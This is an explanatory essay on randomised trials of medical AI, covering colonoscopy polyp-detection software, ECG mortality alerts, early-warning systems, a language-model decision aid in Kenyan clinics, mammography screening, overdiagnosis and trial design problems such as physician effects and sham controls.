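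The rate was higher with the software in all six trials, but the difference was clearly statistically significant only in the Italian and CADDIE trials. Chance could explain some of this inconsistency. If the true gain were 8 percentage points, as in the 2024 meta-analysis, a trial of 900 people would still miss statistical significance about three times in ten. But the average gain in these six trials, weighted by size, is about 5 points. They are not a systematic sample, but the benefit for experienced endoscopists may be smaller than the earlier trials suggested.

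The gain does not depend on one product. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients and estimated increases of 26% for ENDO-AID, 18% for CAD EYE and 15% for GI Genius, with overlapping intervals. Soleymanjahi and colleagues found no difference between types of neural network. These results are good evidence that several opaque models help endoscopists find more small adenomas, whatever image features the models respond to. For advanced lesions, the trials are consistent with a small gain or none, and CADDIE's larger effect still needs to be confirmed in a second trial.

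## Randomised trials of AI alerts that measured patients' health

Deaths are hard to measure in trials of screening software because few people die of the disease soon after being screened. Many hospital patients are at much higher short-term risk, so a trial of software that warns doctors about them can count deaths within months. Such trials are still rare. The cardiologist Eric Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* mentions a 2024 review of 88 randomised trials of medical AI, none of which had mortality as its primary endpoint. The first exception, a trial from Taiwan, came a week later.

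### An alert for patients at risk of dying

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network that estimates from an ECG how likely a patient is to die. The trial included 15,965 patients treated by 39 emergency and internal medicine physicians at two hospitals. The patients' average age was 61, and they needed ECGs for reasons ranging from planned surgery to suspected heart disease, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023). The investigators randomised individual patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

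If a patient in the intervention arm scored higher than 95% of a reference population, as about one hospital patient in ten did, the physician received a message by phone that the ECG indicated a high risk of mortality. The message continued, "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions" (Iapoce, 2024, *AI-Enabled Electrocardiogram Alert Intervention Reduces All-Cause Mortality*). It did not name a disease or suggest a treatment.

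Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention arm and 4.3% in the control arm died, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died over time, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). Among patients with high scores it was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and Topol puts the absolute reduction at 7 deaths per 100. With roughly 800 such patients in each arm, that is about 56 deaths, which is the whole difference between the arms. We would expect this pattern if the alerts caused the benefit, because physicians received no warning about the other patients.

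Most of the deaths avoided were not cardiac. In the high-risk group, heart problems killed 0.2% of patients in the intervention arm and 2.4% in the control arm, a difference that accounts for about 2 of the 7 deaths avoided per 100 patients. The score seems to be a general sign of severe illness. It rose with age, heart rate and an existing warning score based on vital signs, and in the control arm it predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer as well as heart attacks. Many of the investigators could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

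### From the alert to survival

A fall in deaths is stronger evidence of benefit than a rise in detected adenomas, because survival itself matters to patients and physicians who know which patients had alerts cannot easily bias a count of deaths. But an alert saves a life only through a series of other events, which the table shows for the Taiwanese trial using the outcomes that Iapoce and Lin and colleagues list.

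| Step | Outcome listed |
|---|---|
| The model picks out patients who are likely to die | Deaths by score in the control arm |
| The physician reads the message | None |
| The physician re-examines the patient and finds a problem | None |
| The physician orders tests or treatment | Heart and electrolyte tests, drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, intensive care |
| The treatment corrects the problem | None |
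| The patient survives | Deaths within 90 days, with their causes |

High-risk patients in the intervention arm received more intensive care, so physicians acted on the alerts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how this led to fewer deaths. Comparing alerted patients who went to intensive care with those who did not would not help much, because physicians chose whom to send, so randomisation does not make the two groups alike.

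The increase in intensive care may also have harmed patients in the control arm, and a count of deaths cannot rule this out. Both arms shared the same hospitals, so if beds were scarce, an alert might have moved one patient ahead of an equally ill patient in the control arm. Part of the difference in deaths would then reflect worse care for the control patients, and that part would disappear once every patient had the software.

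### The CONCERN early-warning system

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs clearly change. They may check blood pressure every two hours instead of the required six, or withhold a heart drug because the patient's pulse is unusually slow. CONCERN is a machine-learning system that looks for such patterns in nursing records. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see.

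Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the United States. Patients died in 181 of 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN (5.5 per 1,000) and 265 of 27,869 with usual care (9.5 per 1,000). The usual-care group had more intensive care units (12 against 9), where patients are more likely to die. After adjusting for this and for patients' characteristics, the hazard ratio for death was 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78). The average stay was 6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 without.

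Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference in deaths this large, but the way the investigators counted deaths might. They followed each patient only until the first serious event, so they counted a death only if it was that event. If a patient developed sepsis or went unexpectedly to intensive care and died a week later, they recorded the sepsis or the transfer but not the death. Unexpected transfers were about 25% more frequent with CONCERN. A system that moved dying patients to intensive care without saving any of them would also have reduced the number of counted deaths.

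There could be many uncounted deaths. Sepsis or an unexpected transfer was the first event for 1,966 patients with CONCERN and 1,955 without. If a tenth of them later died, each arm would have had nearly 200 more deaths, about as many as the analysis counted in the CONCERN arm. A comparison of all hospital deaths in the two arms would be much more convincing.

CONCERN is also less opaque than the ECG model. Rossetti's *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* describes how clinicians could click on the icon to see which factors had determined the score and the data behind them. The trial tested the score and this explanation together, so it provides little evidence of how well an unexplained score would have worked.

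An accurate alert does not necessarily improve patients' health. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises a trial by Bailey and colleagues (2013) of an earlier warning system, with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The system identified patients who were likely to need intensive care or to die, but sending its alerts to the nurse manager changed neither outcome.

### Alerts that call for a specific action

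Other alerts recommend a next step to the clinician, which makes their effects easier to trace. The EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), randomised 120 primary care teams. Its model checks electrocardiograms for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians received an email suggesting an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and reminders if they neither ordered one nor explained why not.

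Clinicians with the model ordered about as many scans as those without it, but they ordered more of them for patients the model had flagged, and so found more weak hearts. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pooled EAGLE with trials from Taiwan and Nigeria and estimated 36% more new diagnoses (12% to 64%), with no sign that the three trials' results were inconsistent.

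These results are diagnoses rather than health outcomes, but the Taiwanese trial in that analysis also counted deaths and found no difference. Among its 13,631 hospital patients, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of those in the AI arm and 1.1% of the others, according to Balakumar and Chan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence may assist in early detection of decreased ejection fraction*. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 4.3% and 4.5% died within 30 days, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). The null result is almost no evidence about whether early diagnosis helps. Even an excellent treatment could not have made a visible difference, because only about 27 additional patients received a diagnosis, while each arm had about 300 deaths.

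Two further trials measured treatment or its immediate effect. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial with 43,234 patients of an ECG alert for a kind of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the alert and 96 without. Wijnberge and colleagues (2020) tested a warning of low blood pressure during surgery. According to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure when the anaesthetist had the warning and 32.7 minutes without it.

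The blood pressure result is large and easy to explain, since anaesthetists can raise blood pressure within minutes. It is less clear how much patients benefit. Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with later complications, but Sidiropoulou, Tsoumpa and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* that only larger trials could show whether the warning improves recovery.

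### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The alerts described so far each predict one kind of event, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can comment on almost any medical problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested one at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have three years' training. As an officer filled in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o read it and automatically offered advice on diagnosis and treatment.

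The investigators randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The primary endpoint, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI arm and 2.0% in the control arm. The adjusted odds ratio nevertheless favoured AI, at 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08). The direction changed because the analysis adjusted for differences between officers and clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm but only 9% of those in the control arm. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

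This was a null result for patients, but experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records thought the AI arm had better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes. The University of Birmingham reported the experts' finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics, covered 39,849 visits and also pointed to fewer errors.

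AI advice may improve the records of a patient's care without improving the care itself. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a plan for each patient and then revised it after advice from a language model. Physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients, and did not know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. A reviewer who has only the notes cannot tell what the health worker failed to ask or write down. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. The advice led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

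Another explanation for the Kenyan result is that the officers often did not take the advice. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The trial may also have been too small. Serious events are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

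### Should an unexplained fall in deaths persuade a sceptic?

That depends partly on how plausible the benefit was beforehand. In the Taiwanese mortality trial, the overall estimate lies z = 2.1 standard errors from no effect. Such a result is at most exp(z²/2), or about 9, times as probable if the alert works as if it does nothing. A sceptic who had given the alert a one in ten chance of working, perhaps because Bailey's alerts had failed, should raise that to at most one in two after seeing the overall result.

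The high-risk patients provide a better test, because only they could benefit from a warning and the investigators had planned this analysis in advance. For them, z is about 2.7 and the ratio is up to 44, which would raise the same sceptic's confidence to just over 80%. That is enough to take the alert seriously, but the calculation accounts only for chance, not for problems such as competition for beds.

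A larger effect is less likely to be due to chance, but the CONCERN trial shows that even a very clear difference can depend on how investigators count. Very large effects can also be a reason for caution. The 93% reduction in cardiac deaths in Taiwan, for instance, is based on roughly 2 deaths compared with 19.

Replication would add more, particularly by a team with no financial interest in the software. But a repeat of the Taiwanese trial at the same size would have only a 56% chance of reaching statistical significance if the true reduction is 17%. Investigators could instead score every ECG and randomise only the patients with high scores. If the effect on these patients is as large as it appeared, a trial of about 1,200 of them would have an 80% chance of confirming it.

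A dose response would help to show that the alert itself was responsible for the benefit. Investigators could randomly assign some high-risk patients to a phone message and others to a message plus a visit from an emergency team. If deaths fell further with the visit, other explanations would become less likely. Checking whether the benefit rises with the risk score would be less informative, because the patients with the highest scores may be too ill to save.

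A record of what physicians found and did in the hours after each alert would do more to persuade a sceptic than a map of the parts of the ECG that the network responded to.

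## Whether finding more disease helps patients

The Taiwanese alert trial counted deaths, but the trials of mammography and colonoscopy software mostly counted the cancers and adenomas that doctors found. Finding a cancer helps a woman only if the cancer would otherwise have harmed her and treating it sooner works better than treating it later. The table shows what an earlier diagnosis of breast cancer could mean for four women.

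| What the cancer would have done without the software | Effect of finding it now |
|---|---|
| Surfaced before the next screen, too late to cure | She may live many years longer |
| Shown up at the next screen, still curable | She lives as long, perhaps with milder treatment |
| Killed her anyway, because it had already spread | She dies on the same date but knows about the cancer for longer |
| Never caused symptoms | She has treatment that cannot help her |

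A detection rate counts each of these women as one additional cancer. Survival after diagnosis can mislead too. If the third woman dies at 70, diagnosing her at 64 instead of 67 doubles her survival time without lengthening her life. Trials avoid this error by counting deaths from the date of randomisation.

The fourth woman was overdiagnosed. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* distinguishes overdiagnosis from a false positive, which is a suspicious finding that further tests can show to be benign. In overdiagnosis, the biopsy correctly shows cancer, and neither the woman nor her doctor can tell that it would have stayed harmless.

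### When a surrogate is a fair guide

Suppose software leads to ΔD additional detections, and finding one of these lesions brings an average benefit of b. The gain to patients is then roughly

gain = ΔD × b − h

where h stands for harms that the count of detections leaves out, such as extra follow-up examinations. Trials of screening software measure ΔD fairly well. The evidence about b mostly comes from older research, which found that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by about 20–30%. Finding cancers on mammograms therefore helps on average.

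The benefit of finding more lesions with the software depends on which lesions doctors would have missed without it. These may be dangerous tumours at an unusually early stage, or slow-growing ones that are more often harmless than average. Detection is a fair guide to benefit if the additional lesions resemble those that doctors already know are worth treating and the software does no serious harm elsewhere.

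A past correlation between a surrogate and an outcome does not show that improving the surrogate will improve the outcome. Irregular heartbeats predicted death in some heart patients, but the drugs Howick mentions corrected the heartbeats without saving lives. Interval cancers are a better surrogate than cancers found at screening, because they are usually found through symptoms and so are less likely to be harmless. ScreenTrustMRI's broader endpoint, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, is closer still to the deaths that screening is meant to prevent.

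### The 65 extra cancers in MASAI

The MASAI trial shows how hard it can be to interpret additional detections. These are the cancers that doctors diagnosed at screening and during the two years of follow-up:

| | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| Total | 420 | 355 | +65 |

Randomisation should have given the two arms about the same number of women with cancer. The AI arm had 171 more women, but that explains only about one of its 65 extra cancers. Chance could explain more, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 120. For the rest, there must be a similar number of cancers in the control arm that nobody had diagnosed by the end of follow-up. Some of those would surface later and others never would, but the trial has no record of either.

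We would expect an excess of this kind if the software simply brought diagnoses forward. *Overdiagnosis and overtreatment of breast cancer* reports that in older screening trials the first screen found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the second 4.2 and the third 4.5. The first screen found more because it picked up cancers that had accumulated over several years, and the first round with a more sensitive method should do the same. But the excess would look the same after one round if all 65 cancers were harmless.

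Outside estimates of overdiagnosis vary too widely to narrow this down much. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites estimates from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a British estimate that only 3.7% of cancers found at screening are overdiagnosed. Applying 3.7% and 50% to the 76 additional cancers found at screening in MASAI gives between 3 and 38 overdiagnosed cancers. Even that range assumes that cancers found with the software's help are like those that radiologists find without it.

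The pathology reports are also ambiguous. Besides the rise in grade I invasive cancers, the AI arm had 21 more in situ cancers in the milk ducts, 12 of them high-grade and 9 intermediate. Hernström and colleagues consider it useful to find the high-grade ones, which are likely to become invasive, but accept that finding the intermediate ones could add to overdiagnosis. Doctors always treat this kind of cancer once they diagnose it, according to *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, so any overdiagnosis leads to unnecessary treatment.

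If all 65 extra cancers in the AI arm were overdiagnosed, removing them would lower that arm's sensitivity from 80.5% (338 of 420 cancers) to 76.9% (273 of 355), still above the control arm's 73.8%. Both arms would then have 355 cancers, and the AI arm's remaining advantage would come entirely from its 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could easily produce. On this assumption, the trial no longer provides good evidence that AI improved sensitivity.

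### What later rounds could settle

If the 65 cancers were all early diagnoses, doctors should eventually find about 65 more cancers in the control arm than in the AI arm, making the totals roughly equal. The gap would remain if the cancers were all harmless and nobody ever found their counterparts in the control arm.

A second screening round could still mislead, because ordinary screening also finds harmless cancers. If the programme started using AI for everyone, radiologists might find the harmless cancers in the control arm too, and both arms would then have the same total even though nobody had benefited. Investigators therefore need to follow women for years after their last screen. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* adds that overdiagnosis is more likely in older women, but that studies with short follow-up do not show this.

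Even with long follow-up, MASAI may be too small to measure overdiagnosis by comparing the total number of cancers in each arm. After two rounds each arm might have around 750 cancers, and the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 75. Identical totals would be compatible with no overdiagnosis or with several dozen overdiagnosed cancers.

Counting only large cancers would be more informative, because few of them are harmless. Radiologists found some tumours larger than 20 millimetres at screening, and Gommers and colleagues report others among the interval cancers. Together, these total 82 in the AI arm and 96 in the control arm. The rate in the AI arm is 0.85 times the rate in the control arm, with a 95% interval from about 0.63 to 1.14. This difference is promising but could easily be due to chance. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, the AI arm should also have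 fewer large cancers in the second round. Hernström and colleagues think this could happen but say long-term follow-up would have to confirm it.

Deaths would be the most direct evidence, but if one in eight of the women with cancer eventually died of it, each arm would have only about 50 deaths. The trial could then reliably detect a reduction in deaths only if it were about half or more, which is far larger than anyone expects.

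### Why small adenomas matter less

Overdiagnosis is more common in colonoscopy, since most adenomas never become cancer. Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, but most of the extra adenomas that endoscopists find with the software are small. *Artificial intelligence for polyp detection during colonoscopy*, a review of five early trials, found no evidence that detecting more small adenomas prevents more cancer.

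The adenoma detection rate serves as a surrogate mainly because patients of endoscopists with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But an endoscopist who finds many adenomas without help may also look behind more folds and remove polyps more completely. Software that draws boxes on a screen could raise another endoscopist's rate to the same level without improving either habit. The review also cites stronger evidence for the surrogate, that intensive training raised detection rates and reduced cancer risk, but the training could also have improved skills that software does not.

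Removing an adenoma is a much smaller procedure than breast surgery, so overdiagnosis harms each patient less. The larger burden is the follow-up, because doctors ask many people who have had adenomas to return for further colonoscopies. Each one requires emptying the bowel with laxatives and may cause some anxiety about the result.

In *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues report estimates of these effects from a microsimulation, a computer model that follows imaginary patients one by one. The model simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 for ten years after a colonoscopy.

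| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without software | With software | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

For each cancer avoided, about 58 more people would need follow-up. The model predicted almost no change in serious complications, with one extra case of bleeding per 10,000 people and no extra bowel perforations.

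The modellers estimated the 11 cancers from adenoma detection, using the observed relation between endoscopists' detection rates and their patients' later cancers, so the figure is not independent evidence that the surrogate works. The estimate could be too high, because it assumes that finding an adenoma with software prevents as much cancer as having a more skilled endoscopist find one. It could also be too low, because small adenomas often take more than ten years to become cancer.

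In 2022, *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy* modelled the use of software in American screening under other assumptions and produced a much more optimistic forecast. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, the national projection was 7,194 fewer cancers, 2,089 fewer deaths and savings of $290 million a year. These figures depend on the gain in detection persisting through repeated rounds of screening and preventing cancer in the long term.

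### Different verdicts on the same trials

Three expert panels published guidance on the software in March 2025. All three used Soleymanjahi and colleagues' review of 44 randomised trials and microsimulation, but they reached different conclusions.

| Panel | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ | Weak recommendation against routine use | Small, uncertain benefits and burdens for many patients |
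| American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) | No recommendation | Very uncertain evidence and a close trade-off |
| European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) | Weak recommendation in favour | A possible reduction in cancer and deaths is worth the burdens |

The BMJ panel's guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), considers what is best for an individual patient and leaves health-system costs for a later version. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* accepts that adenoma detection is an important surrogate but rates the evidence on cancer and deaths as very uncertain. Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025) quotes AGA's view that the desirable and undesirable effects were closely balanced.

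The ESGE panel itself split 13 to 6 in favour of the software. Its recommendation covers only screening and the follow-up of earlier polyps, whereas the BMJ panel also considered patients with symptoms. All 19 ESGE voters answered the same question with the same figures, so this difference in scope cannot explain their split. They disagreed about whether avoiding roughly one cancer is worth sending 58 people for follow-up.

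That is partly a value judgement, but the two sides also made conflicting factual claims. The majority endorsed a statement that most well-informed patients would want the software, and the minority endorsed one that most would not. Bretthauer and colleagues acknowledge that the BMJ panel had found no relevant studies of what patients think of this trade-off, so both panels inferred patients' views. Researchers could show patients the modelled figures and ask whether they would want the software. Who sat on each panel may also have affected what it inferred. The BMJ panel included three patients and seven methodologists, while the ESGE chose its panel from members with expertise in colonoscopy.

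The recommendations for and against the software differ less in practice than they appear to, because a weak recommendation lets doctors and patients decide otherwise. The BMJ panel says that individual decisions may be appropriate where the software is available. In November 2025 NICE, which advises the health service in England, conditionally recommended five of these products, according to ASGBI's *The AI in the room*. Neither of the statements that the ESGE panel voted on mentions opacity. Its members disagreed about the value of finding more polyps, and an explanation of how the software recognises a polyp would not have settled that.

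### Should hospitals wait for data on deaths?

*Beyond diagnostic accuracy* argues that trials of cancer incidence and mortality are impractical and too expensive, and that microsimulation is the better way to estimate long-term value. The ACCEPT trial shows that such a trial is possible in colonoscopy, but its full results are unlikely before the late 2030s. By then, hospitals will probably have replaced the software it tested, and patients could have missed a real benefit.

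Waiting for evidence that finding more disease helps patients matters less for some tools than for others. MASAI has already shown, at its own sites, that AI saves radiologists' time in breast screening without a large increase in interval cancers, and a screening programme can adopt it for that reason. The programme would have to weigh the time saved against possible overdiagnosis, but it would not have to assume that the extra cancers were worth finding. Polyp-detection software made examinations slightly longer in the trials, so the case for using it depends almost entirely on whether finding more adenomas helps patients.

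The results of a long trial can also remain useful after its software is no longer used. Whether removing small adenomas prevents cancer depends on their biology, which a new version of the software does not change. If ACCEPT shows that removing them prevents cancer, hospitals could use the result to judge a later product that leads endoscopists to find the same kinds of lesions. A product that finds different kinds would need new evidence.

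### Which lesions a model favours

It would therefore help to know which lesions a model favours. The earlier formula can treat each kind of lesion separately:

gain = ΔD₁b₁ + ΔD₂b₂ + … − h

Here ΔD₁ might be the number of additional adenomas of up to 5 millimetres, ΔD₂ the number of additional advanced ones, and b₁ and b₂ the benefit of finding one of each. Two products could raise the adenoma detection rate equally but differ greatly in how many cancers they prevent. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA guideline, similarly says in Patient Care Online's *AGA* (2025) that current software finds lesions that are easy to detect and needs to find the difficult ones.

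The same problem can arise when developers update mammography software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared version 1.7 of Transpara, the one used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share hardly changed for cancers that surfaced between screens (44.5% against 45.0%). The update was better at recognising cancers that radiologists already found, so it may help patients less than the rise to 93.5% suggests.

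In MASAI, AI-supported screening found more of most types of cancer but fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 against 40 in the control arm. Lobular cancers often look subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers, so it would matter if AI were worse at finding them. The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that did not find lower AI scores for lobular cancers. They also describe a Spanish study that found fewer lobular cancers with AI, though its numbers were small too.

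Investigators can learn all this from scores and pathology reports without knowing which image features the model responds to, though knowing them might give an earlier warning. If developers discovered that a mammography model relied heavily on tiny calcium deposits, a common sign of in situ cancer, they could expect it to find more in situ cancers and plan a trial to check for overdiagnosis. They would still need to count the cancers to test that prediction, and follow patients to learn whether detecting the cancers helped them.

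## What a trial tests: the algorithm or the way it is used

Investigators who test a mammography product assign women to a kind of care that includes one version of the software, a threshold, a way of displaying the output, the radiologists who look at it, and rules about what happens next. If radiologists find more cancers, that is the effect of the whole package, not of the neural network alone. The same network in a different package could help less, or do harm.

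The two studies of Transpara used it differently. In the German screening study it could only add a check, whereas in the Swedish MASAI trial a score below 10 removed the second radiologist. If the software scored a tumour too low, two readers still examined the images in Germany, but only one did in Sweden.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 women in a screening programme have cancer and the software gives 60 of them a high score. Two radiologists together find 80% of cancers, and one alone finds 70%. If the software sends high-scoring images to a meeting, the radiologists there recognise a third of the cancers that both readers missed.

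| Arrangement | High-scoring cancers found (of 60) | Low-scoring cancers found (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no software | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Two radiologists, then a meeting about high scores | 52 | 16 | 68 |
| Two radiologists for high scores, one for low scores | 48 | 14 | 62 |

The software gives every woman the same score in both arrangements, but one finds four more cancers than ordinary double reading and the other finds two fewer. The MASAI trial used something like the last arrangement and found more cancers than double reading, with far fewer readings. The scores and marks almost certainly changed how the radiologists read the images, an effect the invented example leaves out.

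If m is the model version, t the threshold, d the display, c the clinicians and r the rules for follow-up, a trial estimates

effect = E[Y(m, t, d, c, r)] − E[Y(usual care)]

where E stands for the average outcome among patients like those in the trial. The estimate is for one combination of the five. It does not show what would happen if a hospital changed the threshold or employed less experienced clinicians, and the model's accuracy does not show this either. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that the effect of acting on a prediction depends on how people and institutions respond to it.

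A drug and the way it is used also form a package, as Ratti and Zuchowski recognise with their concept of an intervention ensemble. But drug developers usually try many combinations before a large trial, whereas most AI trials test only one. The British EDITH trial is a partial exception because each centre will use a single product in both of its AI arms. Comparing those arms will show whether it is better to use the AI to replace a reader or to triage.

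### When only a few clinicians take part

Enrolling many patients does not protect a trial from differences between clinicians. Genin and Grote use the term "physician effect" for an individual physician's influence on a patient's outcome, separate from the effect of the treatment. Suppose three senior and three junior endoscopists take part in a colonoscopy trial, and the investigators randomly choose three of the six to use the software with all their patients. The seniors cannot be split evenly between the two arms, and there is a one in ten chance that all three end up in the same arm.

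Recruiting more patients does not solve this. If detection rates vary between endoscopists with a standard deviation of σ, and each arm has k endoscopists, the standard error of the difference between the arms is at least

σ√(2/k)

however many patients each endoscopist examines. With σ = 8 percentage points and k = 3, that is 6.5 points, almost as large as the average gain of 8 points in the 2024 meta-analysis of colonoscopy trials. An analysis that treats all the patients as independent ignores this source of error, so its confidence interval is too narrow.

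Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to physicians first and then randomising each physician-patient pair to AI-supported or usual care. Every physician then treats patients in both arms, so investigators can compare each physician's results with and without the software. The physician's general skill affects both sets of results, so it largely cancels out. If patients were randomised first, staff who knew a patient's arm might send the difficult cases in one arm to senior colleagues. MASAI came close to the recommended design, since the same radiologists read mammograms from both arms.

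When a trial randomises pairs, doctors can carry habits learned from the software over to control patients, which hides part of its benefit. Randomising doctors, as Soleymanjahi and colleagues suggested, avoids this and becomes practical when many doctors take part. With 50 endoscopists in each arm, the minimum standard error in the example falls to 1.6 points. It is better to randomise pairs and accept some carry-over when there are only six endoscopists.

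In either design, the result depends on who takes part. In Tschandl and colleagues' (2020) experiment, inexperienced dermatologists benefited much more from AI advice than experienced ones. Genin and Grote infer that a trial with mostly senior clinicians would find little benefit, while one with mostly junior clinicians would overestimate the benefit because it would seldom include an experienced clinician who gave up a correct diagnosis.

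In the colonoscopy trial by Hsu and colleagues, adenoma detection rose by about 10 percentage points among junior endoscopists and 4 among senior ones. If these gains are real, the same software would produce an overall gain of about 9 points in a trial where juniors did 80% of the procedures, and about 5 in one where they did 20%. Readers therefore need to know how experienced the clinicians in each arm were. Only one of the seven trials that Genin and Grote reviewed reported this.

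### Competition with the machine

Clinicians may also work differently because they know investigators are comparing them with software. Researchers use the term "John Henry effect" when people in a control group compete with the experimental group, after the railway worker in American folklore who died from working so hard to outdo a steam drill. An endoscopist without the software might search more carefully to show that she does not need it, which would hide part of the software's benefit.

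Pu Wang and colleagues, who ran two trials of polyp-detection software, worried more about the endoscopists who had it. These endoscopists might become more vigilant to beat the software, which would raise their detection rate, or they might relax and rely on the software, which would lower the rate.

If the software keeps endoscopists more vigilant for years, patients benefit, so that vigilance counts as part of the effect of using it. Extra effort in the control arm biases the comparison, because it is not part of usual care and will probably stop when the trial ends.

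### The trial with a sham system

In Wang and colleagues' first trial, published in 2019, the endoscopists knew whether the software was on. In 2020, the team tried to replicate the result with endoscopists who did not know. For the control arm, the team built a sham system that drew alert boxes on things that resemble polyps, such as bubbles, faeces, undigested food and wrinkles in the bowel lining. It did not track real polyps.

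In both arms, the boxes appeared on a second monitor that only a senior endoscopist could see. This observer used a laser pointer to show the operating endoscopist where each box was on the main screen. The operator was not supposed to know which system had produced the boxes. The real software increased the detection of small polyps.

Being watched by a senior colleague may have made the operators in both arms more careful (a Hawthorne effect). This does not favour either arm, but it makes the software's effect harder to predict when nobody is watching.

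Genin and Grote object mainly to the false alerts. An observer pointed out bubbles and debris to endoscopists in the control arm, who had to look at them, so the trial compared the software with a distraction instead of with no software. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 30% of patients unaided and 35% with the software, but false alerts reduce their unaided rate to 27%. The trial would then report a gain of 8 percentage points when the true gain is 5. Genin and Grote add that misleading the endoscopists put patients at unnecessary risk.

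They are right about the direction of the bias, but nobody has measured its size. Real software also marks bubbles and folds by mistake, so some of the distraction was common to both arms. Dozens of trials without a sham have also found gains in adenoma detection. Competition and other effects of knowing which arm a patient is in may have influenced those results, but false alerts in the control arm cannot explain them. The two designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more likely that the software helps.

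Genin and Grote suggest other ways to run the control arm. A person in another room could watch the video and generate the alerts, so that the endoscopist would not know whether they came from a human or a machine. This would compare the software with human help, so investigators would need a third arm to learn whether the software is better than no help. Alternatively, a senior colleague could supervise the control examinations without giving false alerts. That would be a severe test, because the software would have to outperform two clinicians working together.

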